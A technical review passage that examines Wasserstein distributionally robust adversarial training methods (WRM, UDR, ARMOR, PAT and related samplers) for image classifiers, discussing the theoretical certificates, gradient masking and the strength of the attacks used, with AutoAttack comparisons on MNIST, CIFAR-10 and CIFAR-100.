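If an image has a loss of 0.01, a gradient length of 0.05 and a curvature limit of 0.74, the loss can't reach 0.69 within an L2 distance of about 1.3, so the model makes no errors that close to the image. A curvature of 0.74 is the most that a penalty of 0.37 can offset.

But a network can also have small gradients without being more robust. Suppose a two-label network gives the true label a lead of 3, and we triple all its scores. Its predictions and distances to misclassification stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient at the image becomes about 128 times smaller. An attack with a fixed penalty would move the image by a squared distance about 16,000 times smaller. The orders-of-magnitude differences that Sinha and colleagues found could therefore reflect confident outputs as well as robustness.

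The 98% figure does not settle the question either, because the proposed concavity check is applied only at the training images themselves. In the example, tripling the scores reduces the curvature at the image by a factor of about 40 but increases it ninefold at the decision boundary. A saturated network would therefore pass the check easily even if its loss curved sharply farther from the images. Measuring the curvature along the path from each image to its adversarial version would be more informative.

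The PGD results are better evidence of robustness, because small gradients alone do not normally stop PGD, and WRM still made the fewest errors in the main test. WRM's higher error rate under large L∞ attacks also shows that its gradients gave attackers some useful information, since gradient-based attacks succeeded there.

Sinha and colleagues also lowered the attack's penalty until each network misclassified a particular image of an 8. WRM classified the altered image as a 3, and it looked like a reasonable 3 to a human. They report that, on other digits too, the altered image resembled the predicted digit more consistently with WRM than with the other methods. Gradients that point towards recognisable digits are unlikely to be noise, but a few pictures can't show how often the attack missed a smaller change that would also have caused an error.

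By present standards, the evaluation lacks several checks. It uses only fifteen attack steps, and the paper does not show that the attacks had converged. It includes no gradient-free attack, although Square Attack is often the strongest part of AutoAttack on MNIST. It also omits attacks with the DLR loss or rescaled scores, which would reveal saturation, and does not repeat the attacks with different seeds. Sinha and colleagues could not have used AutoAttack, which did not exist until 2020, but black-box attacks and longer PGD runs were already available.

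### How the certificate works

The certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried. For the whole population of images from which the training set comes, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + (mean penalised loss on the training images) + ε_n(t)

Here ρ is the limit on the mean squared L2 distance, n is the number of training images, and ε_n(t) allows for the difference between those images and the population. The bound holds for every ρ and every γ, so an evaluator can choose the penalty γ that gives the lowest bound.

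Leaving out the statistical term, the proof takes only a few lines. Because φ_γ is the highest penalised loss over all destinations, any particular destination z satisfies

ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z0) + γc(z, z0)

Averaging both sides over all the adversary's moves gives the mean penalised loss plus γ times the mean cost, and the budget limits the mean cost to ρ.

For a fixed γ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ with slope γ. The true worst-case loss is concave in ρ and never exceeds the certificate. The two meet at the radius the adversary reaches on the training images, where the certificate equals the average loss on the adversarial images. Further from that radius, the certificate usually overstates the worst-case loss.

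Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate alongside the worst-case loss on the test set for the synthetic data and MNIST. The two almost coincided on the synthetic data near the radius reached in training, while the certificate stayed above the measured loss on MNIST. However, they estimated the worst-case loss with the same kind of penalised gradient ascent that they used to compute the certificate. If that search missed the highest losses, both curves would be too low, so comparing them is not an independent check of the certificate.

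### From a certified loss to an error rate

A certified loss becomes easier to interpret when converted into a limit on the error rate. If a network misclassifies a point, some wrong label has a probability at least as high as the true label's, so the true label's probability is at most 1/2. The cross-entropy at that point is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Correct predictions have a loss of at least zero, so

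error rate × 0.693 ≤ average loss

A certified loss of 0.2 limits the error rate to 0.2/0.693, or 29%. The error rate would reach that limit only if every misclassified point had a loss of exactly 0.693 and every other point had a loss of zero. Real errors usually have a higher loss, so the actual error rate is probably well below the limit. If the errors had an average loss of 2.3, the error rate would be at most 8.7%. The certificate doesn't guarantee that errors have a higher loss, because an adversary might choose points just across the decision boundary.

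The limit soon becomes useless as the budget grows. The next table uses WRM's MNIST penalty of 0.37 and assumes a mean penalised loss of 0.05, a figure invented for illustration. The last column gives the largest L∞ budget that fits inside the L2 budget. It equals the L2 distance divided by 28, because shifting all 784 pixels by ε gives an L2 norm of 28ε.

| Root mean square L2 distance | Certified loss | Limit on the error rate | L∞ budget covered |
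|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.073 | 10.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 20.5% | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 0.418 | 60.4% | 0.036 |
| 1.5 | 0.879 | none | 0.054 |

Even if the mean penalised loss were zero, the term γρ alone would reach 0.693 at an L2 distance of 1.37. At this penalty, the certificate therefore cannot guarantee any accuracy beyond that distance, which covers an L∞ budget of only 0.049. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 allows L2 distances of up to 8.4, so the certificate guarantees no accuracy there. A smaller γ would make γρ grow more slowly, but it would also raise the mean penalised loss and make that loss harder to compute.

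### When the bound fails

The theorem requires the true maximum of the penalised loss for every image, but gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak and return too low a value. The number computed from that value may be smaller than the worst-case loss, and then it is not a certificate. This can happen when γ is too small for the network's curvature, or at any γ if the network uses ReLUs.

The 2% of MNIST images that failed the concavity check could make the limit on the error rate too low. If the search underestimated their penalised losses by an average of 5, the mean would be too low by 0.1 and the limit by 14 percentage points. A safer calculation counts those images as errors, which adds 2 percentage points to the limit, and uses the penalised loss only for the others. Even this is rigorous only if the search reaches the true maximum on all the remaining images, and a concavity check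 at the images themselves does not guarantee that.

The statistical term causes a different problem. Sinha and colleagues left it out of their plots, so the plotted values do not certify the population loss. For a loss that changes at a limited rate as the weights change, the term is

ε_n(t) = b₁√(d(LD + M)/n) + b₂(LD + M)√(t/n)

where d is the number of weights, D is the diameter of the set of permitted weights, M bounds the loss at one setting of the weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. In this formula, L is the rate at which the loss changes with the weights. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so for a network with 600,000 weights √(d/n) is about 3.2, even before multiplying by the other factors. The certificate provides no information once the total exceeds 0.693. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical use.

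The gap between training and test performance is also a practical problem. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that Wasserstein training still leads to robust overfitting because it doesn't account for statistical error. To correct this, the paper proposes an adversary that can also change the data distribution within a limit on KL divergence.

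An evaluator can avoid the statistical term by computing the penalised loss on the test images, which gives the test-set certificate described earlier. This certificate is the most useful version for comparison with white-box attacks, which are also run on a fixed test set. It still requires a reliable search on every image.

### Tests by other researchers

WRM did less well when other researchers tested it on MNIST, but they used different penalties, budgets and comparison methods. The first such test was in Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, presented at a 2017 workshop. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi presented *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, an early version of their work, at the same workshop. Staib and Jegelka compared WRM with plain training, FGSM, iterated FGSM and two distributional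 methods of their own. Their methods store a perturbation allowance for each training image, starting at 0.1 in L∞, and pool these allowances within each batch under a W2 limit.

Staib and Jegelka attacked the networks with 15 steps of iterated FGSM at L∞ budgets up to 0.2. The network trained with iterated FGSM performed best. WRM performed about as well as their one-step method and worse than their multi-step method. They repeated the attack in L2, with budgets up to 2.0. Although WRM was the only method trained for L2, it performed worse than the networks trained with FGSM and iterated FGSM in L∞.

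Staib and Jegelka tried nine values of γ for WRM between 0.0001 and 1 and chose the best, 0.001, which is about 370 times smaller than the value in the original experiment. With this γ, erasing an average digit, an L2 move of 9.21, incurs a penalty of only about 0.08, compared with 31 in the original experiment. The penalty therefore hardly restrained the adversary, and the inner search was far outside the range in which the theory guarantees success. The nine values included 0.3, close to the original, but it did worse in these tests.

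These results fit the original paper's finding that WRM does worse than L∞ methods at large budgets. They also show that WRM's advantage over L2 methods matched to its radius does not extend to every competing method. Other differences may have contributed, since WRM used ELUs and Adam while the other networks used ReLUs and stochastic gradient descent.

Staib and Jegelka suggest that distributional training may not have reached its optimum, or that it traded a higher pointwise loss for protection against a stronger adversary. A shared-budget attack could test the second explanation, but they used only pointwise attacks.

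In a later test, Bui and colleagues found a much larger gap. The table gives their MNIST results at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The B&B attack starts from a point found by PGD and follows the decision boundary.

| Network | Clean | PGD | B&B | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRM, γ = 0.05 | 91.8% | 27.1% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| PGD-AT | 99.4% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 88.9% |

The attack budget accounts for much of WRM's poor result. An attack that shifts every pixel by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4. The penalty for this change is 3.5 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 26 with the original coefficient. WRM was therefore unlikely to train on changes this large, whereas PGD-AT trained at the attack's budget. The choice of network also mattered. Bui and colleagues obtained results similar to the original ones with the same small network, but found WRM much less effective on larger networks. If those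 networks used the usual ReLUs, no penalty could have guaranteed a reliable inner search. The low clean accuracy also suggests that training went badly.

The results also suggest some gradient masking. The WRM network's accuracy was six times as high under PGD as under AutoAttack, and B&B found most of the errors that PGD had missed. For PGD-AT, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack was only 5.1 points. WRM can therefore produce a network on which PGD greatly overstates robustness. This does not prove that the 2018 network masked its gradients, because its penalty and architecture were different.

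The same sign did not appear on CIFAR-10. The next table adds AutoAttack results for the six WRM networks that Bui and colleagues trained at different penalties, with an attack budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRM, γ = 5 | 90.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| WRM, γ = 1 | 86.7% | 33.9% | 32.6% |
| WRM, γ = 0.5 | 83.7% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| WRM, γ = 0.25 | 79.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
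| WRM, γ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| WRM, γ = 0.05 | 65.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD-AT | 86.4% | 46.0% | 42.5% |

WRM's accuracy was 1.1 to 3.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while PGD-AT's was 3.5 points lower. These results show no sign that WRM resists PGD in particular.

When Bui and colleagues compared WRM with other methods, they listed only the network with γ = 0.5, which was 2.7 points less accurate than PGD-AT under AutoAttack. With γ = 0.1, WRM was 2.7 points more accurate than PGD-AT under the same attack. If they tested WRM on 1,000 images, as they did PGD-AT, that lead is only about 1.2 standard errors, treating the two sets of results as independent. The lead also came with a loss of almost 15 points in clean accuracy.

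## Later comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-10, WRM beat PGD-AT under AutoAttack only with a loss of at least 7 points of clean accuracy. Later methods were designed to add distributional robustness to adversarial training without that loss, and some were tested against stronger attacks than the 2018 experiment used. Their gains under AutoAttack are mostly between half a point and three points, so each result depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained.

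### Small gains that survive AutoAttack

UDR has the most thorough evaluation. Bui and colleagues trained models with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and a UDR version of each on three datasets, and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on the other two datasets. Each cell gives the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack, then UDR's.

| Baseline | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 |
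|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

UDR did better in all nine comparisons. If it made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The results are probably not fully independent, and 1,000 images are too few to establish most of the gains individually. Each method also has only one figure, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Even so, it is hard to attribute nine wins out of nine to chance alone. The gains did not generally come with lower clean accuracy either. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 86.4% for PGD-AT, rose by 3.6 points for TRADES and fell by 1.8 points for MART.

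The results show no sign that UDR's robustness is specific to PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than under 200 steps of PGD by 2.8 to 5.1 points for the baselines and 3.7 to 5.0 points for the UDR networks. Bui and colleagues also tested networks on PGD images made to attack other networks. Accuracy under these transfer attacks never fell below 58.9%, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected.

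The gains were smaller on a WideResNet-34-10. For this model, Bui and colleagues used the training settings recommended in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* and omitted the clean-image term from PGD-AT. This time they ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.

| Baseline | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% | 0.86 points |
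| TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% | 0.63 points |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% | 0.49 points |

If the networks disagreed on 15% of the images, as assumed earlier, the z values would be about 2.2, 1.6 and 1.3. All three gains are in the same direction, but they are no larger than those other researchers obtained by retuning a baseline. Bui and colleagues also note that RobustBench lists 56.17% for TRADES combined with AWP, higher than any of their results. They did not try UDR with that combination.

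Adversarial distributional training, which limits the perturbation of each image separately, as is usual, followed a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks and counted an image as robust only if six white-box attacks at 8/255 all failed on it. Their best version was robust on 50.56% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 48.26% for PGD-AT, and on 27.13% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 24.49%.

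Combining the attacks was a useful precaution because another defence in the comparison, feature scattering, kept 70.85% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features. The three versions of adversarial distributional training had no such weakness, and their accuracy stayed between 51.2% and 53.3% under every attack except the single-step FGSM.

Dong and colleagues also ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby inputs. With 2,048 samples per step, it left their best network with 56.27% accuracy, more than the white-box attacks did. They take this as evidence against gradient masking. But the last doubling, from 1,024 samples to 2,048, still lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so the attack had not converged. Their main experiments do not include AutoAttack.

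When Dong and colleagues adopted the improved training settings of Rice and colleagues, including early stopping, PGD-AT's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose from 49.40% to 54.20%. Their method's gain over PGD-AT shrank from 2.29 points to 0.81.

Both UDR and adversarial distributional training therefore gained about 2.3 points over a weaker PGD-AT baseline and about 0.8 over a stronger one. Part of their benefit may be something that better training already provides, such as reduced robust overfitting. However, both later experiments also used a larger network, so the change in settings may not fully explain the smaller gains.

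Dong and colleagues have some evidence that spreading out the adversarial images helps. In one version of their method, they varied the weight on the entropy term from 0 to 1. Robustness generally improved as the weight increased, then fell when it was too large. Since the search procedure stayed the same, this tests the proposed mechanism better than a comparison with PGD-AT does. The best version takes five random samples at each attack step, so training takes about five times as long as PGD-AT with the same number of steps.

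### UDR's larger gains on MNIST and under C&W

The most dramatic results for UDR come from attacking the MNIST networks beyond their training budget of 0.3. Bui and colleagues used 200 steps of PGD:

| L∞ budget | TRADES | UDR version of TRADES | MART | UDR version of MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.5% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 95.8% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 88.8% |
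| 0.425 | 0.1% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% |

High accuracy at a perturbation of 0.4 is possible on MNIST, because a network that separates dark from light at 0.5 can still recover most of the digit. TRADES training did not require a threshold of exactly 0.5. It moved pixels by at most 0.3, and a threshold of 0.35 would have handled those changes equally well.

But the 94.5% accuracy under PGD at 0.4 is too high. AutoAttack reduced the same method's accuracy to 92.2% at 0.3, and robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows. The two attacks used different numbers of images, but the standard error on 1,000 images is only about 0.8 points here. PGD must therefore have missed some adversarial examples at 0.4, and nobody knows how many. Square Attack would be a natural next test.

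The UDR networks may also have trained against a much larger budget than the baselines. On MNIST, the pull that keeps UDR's altered images near the originals uses the L∞ norm, so it affects only the pixel that has moved furthest. The other pixels can keep moving for 40 steps of 0.01 from a starting point up to 0.3 away, so some could end up as much as 0.7 from their original values. Bui and colleagues report how far the adversary moved only for CIFAR-10, where they used an L2 pull on all the pixels. They also ran their control with a larger ε only on CIFAR-10. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the UDR networks differ from the baselines, but weak evidence that sharing a budget caused the difference.

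On the wide CIFAR-10 networks, UDR's gains were also larger under an L2 C&W attack than under AutoAttack. With the attack's constant c at 0.5, accuracy was 40.85% for PGD-AT and 47.31% for UDR, a gain of 6.46 points, compared with 0.86 under AutoAttack. Averaged over three values of c, the gains were 5.25 points over PGD-AT, 1.92 over TRADES and 4.91 over PGD-AT with AWP.

These figures are hard to interpret because Bui and colleagues used a fixed c, so the results depend partly on the scale of each network's scores. Raising c from 0.5 to 1.0 cut PGD-AT's accuracy from 40.85% to 12.95%, so the attack at 0.5 had not changed many images enough to cause an error. Recording the smallest successful distance for each image, or running AutoAttack in L2, would show whether UDR improves L2 robustness.

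On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack results use a budget of about 2.6/255. Bui and colleagues also retrained the networks at the usual 8/255 but attacked them only with PGD. In that test, UDR gained 3.7 points over PGD-AT (22.8% to 26.5%), 0.5 over TRADES and 0.3 over MART. At the smaller budget, the gain over MART was the largest in the table. They found MART sensitive to the budget, with a large drop in clean accuracy at 8/255, so the MART comparisons may depend more on MART's settings than on UDR.

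### Adding ARMOR's reweighting

ARMOR moves images and also gives more weight to those with the highest penalised losses. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2023) adds this reweighting to UDR, TRADES and MART. It keeps each method's transport cost unchanged, so the matched baseline is the same method without the reweighting. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

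| Baseline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| UDR version of PGD-AT | 48.4% → 48.6% | 41.9% → 43.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 49.9% |
| MART | 48.2% → 50.6% | 44.8% → 50.2% |

Birrell and Ebrahimi highlight that ARMOR's version of TRADES improves on UDR's by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. It improves on plain TRADES by 2.7 and 3.2 points.

The main weakness is that Birrell and Ebrahimi copied the TRADES and MART results from Bui and colleagues' paper. But they reran UDR's version of PGD-AT with the original code, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% instead of the published 44.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.7%, so the rerun probably reached a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The 3.6-point difference in robust accuracy between the two papers is larger than ARMOR's gain over either copied baseline on CIFAR-10,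 and ARMOR gained 0.2 points over the rerun baseline.

ARMOR also has more settings to tune, including the radius, the scale of the transport cost and the choice of divergence. The gains over TRADES and MART could come from that tuning, differences in the code or the reweighting itself. Retraining all the baselines in the same code with the same amount of tuning would help separate these explanations.

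ARMOR's reweighting does not seem to have caused the failure seen in GAIRAT, whose gain under PGD became a loss under AutoAttack. ARMOR's version of TRADES gained more under AutoAttack than under PGD on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it gained 3.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.6 under PGD. Its accuracy there was almost the same under PGD (50.3%) and AutoAttack (49.9%), while plain TRADES had a gap of three points. Some of the AutoAttack gain could be due to easier images if Birrell and Ebrahimi ran the attack on a different subset from Bui and colleagues.

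Birrell and Shen's 2026 theory paper starts from the premise that experiments have already shown the benefits of both UDR's soft cost and ARMOR's reweighting. Consistent but small gains under AutoAttack support this premise for the soft cost. The evidence for reweighting will remain weaker until someone repeats the comparison with retrained baselines.

### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

The theory behind UDR and ARMOR is distributional, but the experiments above test only the pointwise threat model. Bai and colleagues trained and tested their networks against a perturbation budget shared across images. In 2025 they fine-tuned five WideResNets from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 epochs. They measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for the pointwise threat model and 20 steps of W-PGD for the W2 threat model, both at 8/255.

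| Original training | Clean | Pointwise | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Data filtering, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
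| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks lost some clean accuracy, in addition to the pointwise losses on the three that had used extra data. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch against both threat models might avoid the pointwise losses.

The table shows the best of eight settings for each network, and the choice of setting mattered a great deal. Bai and colleagues either randomised and retrained the last layer or added noise to the whole network and retrained all of it, using two learning rates and two ways of updating the sensitivity estimate. On the TRADES network, W2 accuracy ranged from 37.91% to 50.53%, and retraining only the last layer always made it worse. On the network with extra photographs, only one of the eight settings beat the original, by 1.15 points, which could easily happen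 by chance with eight attempts.

There is also no control for the extra training. The two networks that gained in both threat models had trained only on CIFAR-10, and another 20 epochs of ordinary TRADES might have improved them too. Noise and resetting the learning rate could have helped regardless of which adversary supplied the images.

The pointwise attack was too weak to establish whether gains of two or three points were real. The original TRADES network kept 57.05% accuracy under this attack, but it keeps only 53.08% under AutoAttack. If Bai and colleagues used the same step size as in training, ε/20, the attack could move a pixel by at most ε in 20 steps, which is not enough to cross its permitted range. The fine-tuned networks need to be tested with AutoAttack.

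The W2 result has a similar but larger problem, because W-PGD with the ReDLR loss also generated the training images. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, W2 accuracy was on average 16 points lower under WDA than under W-PGD, so the fine-tuned networks' true W2 accuracy is probably well below the figures in the table.

This does not mean the gains are false. WDA would presumably lower the original networks' accuracy too, and if it lowered the fine-tuned networks' accuracy by the same amount, the gains would not change. The gain on the TRADES network would disappear only if WDA lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by 7.5 points more than the original's. That could happen if fine-tuning trained the network to resist the way W-PGD divides the budget. For example, the loss might become flatter around images that are still close to an error, so that W-PGD allocates too little of the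 budget to them. Running WDA on each network before and after fine-tuning would test this.

### Training on random perturbations

Two newer methods add random noise to the search for adversarial images. Xu and Zhu fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with five seeds. Their samplers produce eight altered versions of each image. They report error rates under PGD, which the next table shows as accuracy. The largest L∞ budget was 0.015, or about 3.8/255.

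| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 0.015 | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.7% | 9.3% | 19 s |
| WRM | 93.7% | 13.7% | 195 s |
| Langevin sampler | 87.9% | 65.0% | 711 s |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampler | 88.9% | 65.9% | 1,022 s |

The gain of about 52 points over WRM is far too large to come from variation between seeds, but the 0.9-point difference between the two samplers could, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors over five runs. Repeating the training makes these results less dependent on the seed than single runs, but the comparison leaves out PGD-AT and every attack other than PGD.

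WRM was also a weak baseline here. Xu and Zhu gave all the methods the same penalty, equivalent to γ = 5, which was the least robust of the six WRM settings that Bui and colleagues tried. The same penalty limits a noisy adversary much less. Each Langevin step adds noise with a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.07 to every pixel value, and the penalty then removes 10% of the distance from the original. If the code follows the published update rule, the noise alone would move each value by a standard deviation of about 0.16 over 20 steps, more than ten times the largest attack budget.

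Much of the samplers' advantage may therefore come from training on very noisy images, regardless of how the noise affects the search. Plain training with Gaussian noise of the same size would test this. Comparisons with WRM at a smaller γ and PGD-AT at 4/255 would show whether the samplers improve on existing methods.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) did include PGD-AT. Its method, PAT, aims at probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation leaves a network's prediction unchanged. PAT also generates images with Langevin steps, then gives slightly less weight to those with the highest losses, whereas a distributionally robust adversary would give them more. Each cell in the table gives PGD-AT's result followed by PAT's. The last column is probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale tested, 0.2.

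| Dataset and network | PGD | C&W | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80% → 32.53% | 44.94% → 30.51% | 77.03% → 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 46.54% → 31.94% | 44.33% → 29.91% | 79.98% → 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48% → 17.50% | 21.18% → 14.87% | 46.90% → 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 24.04% → 17.26% | 22.00% → 15.98% | 58.99% → 67.12% |

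PAT handled random perturbations better in all four comparisons, by 2.2 to 12.9 points. Under worst-case attacks it lost 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100, which is more than the "nominal decrease" Zhang and colleagues describe. The main results do not include AutoAttack, which could only lower PAT's scores further. To close the gap on CIFAR-10, it would have to lower PGD-AT's scores by many more points than PAT's.

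Robustness to random noise is a poor guide to white-box robustness. In the same experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM images had 88.88% probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-10 at a scale of 0.1 but only 0.01% accuracy under PGD. The two percentages may be based on different sets of images. PAT's probabilistic robustness at that scale, 95.53%, is higher than its clean accuracy of 82.44%, so Zhang and colleagues presumably measured probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classified correctly before the perturbation.

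The weighting can hardly explain PAT's results if PAT uses the paper's example setting, β = 0.001, because two images whose losses differ by 2 would then have weights that differ by only 0.2%. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD accuracy was 32.53% with the weights and 32.15% without them. Most of PAT's drop in accuracy under attack must therefore come from training on Langevin samples instead of PGD images. This is also a reason to be cautious about Xu and Zhu's samplers until someone compares them with PGD-AT.

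### The results side by side

The next table compares each method with its closest baseline under the strongest attack in its main experiments. Positive numbers mean the newer method did better. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so it also checks for gradient masking.

| Method | Dataset | Strongest attack | Gain over matched baseline, in points | Masking checks reported |
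|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | PGD-AT +2.3, TRADES +0.8, MART +0.9 | AutoAttack, B&B, transfer |
| UDR, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 10,000 images | PGD-AT +0.9, TRADES +0.6, AWP +0.5 | AutoAttack |
| UDR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | PGD-AT +2.6, TRADES +1.1, MART +3.7 | AutoAttack, B&B |
| Adversarial distributional training | CIFAR-10 | Six white-box attacks combined | PGD-AT +2.3 (+0.8 under PGD with a stronger baseline) | SPSA, transfer, loss surfaces |
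| Adversarial distributional training | CIFAR-100 | White-box attacks combined | PGD-AT +2.6 | Several attack losses |
| ARMOR | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | UDR +0.2, TRADES +2.7, MART +2.4 (last two baselines copied) | AutoAttack |
| ARMOR | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | UDR +1.9, TRADES +3.2, MART +5.4 (last two baselines copied) | AutoAttack |
| Wasserstein fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | W-PGD for W2, PGD for pointwise | W2 +1.2 to +9.7, pointwise −3.1 to +2.9 | None |
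| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampler | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | PGD | WRM +52.3 at the same penalty, no PGD-AT baseline | None |
| PAT | CIFAR-10 | C&W | PGD-AT −14.4 on both networks | None in the main results |
| PAT | CIFAR-100 | C&W | PGD-AT −6.3 and −6.0 | None in the main results |
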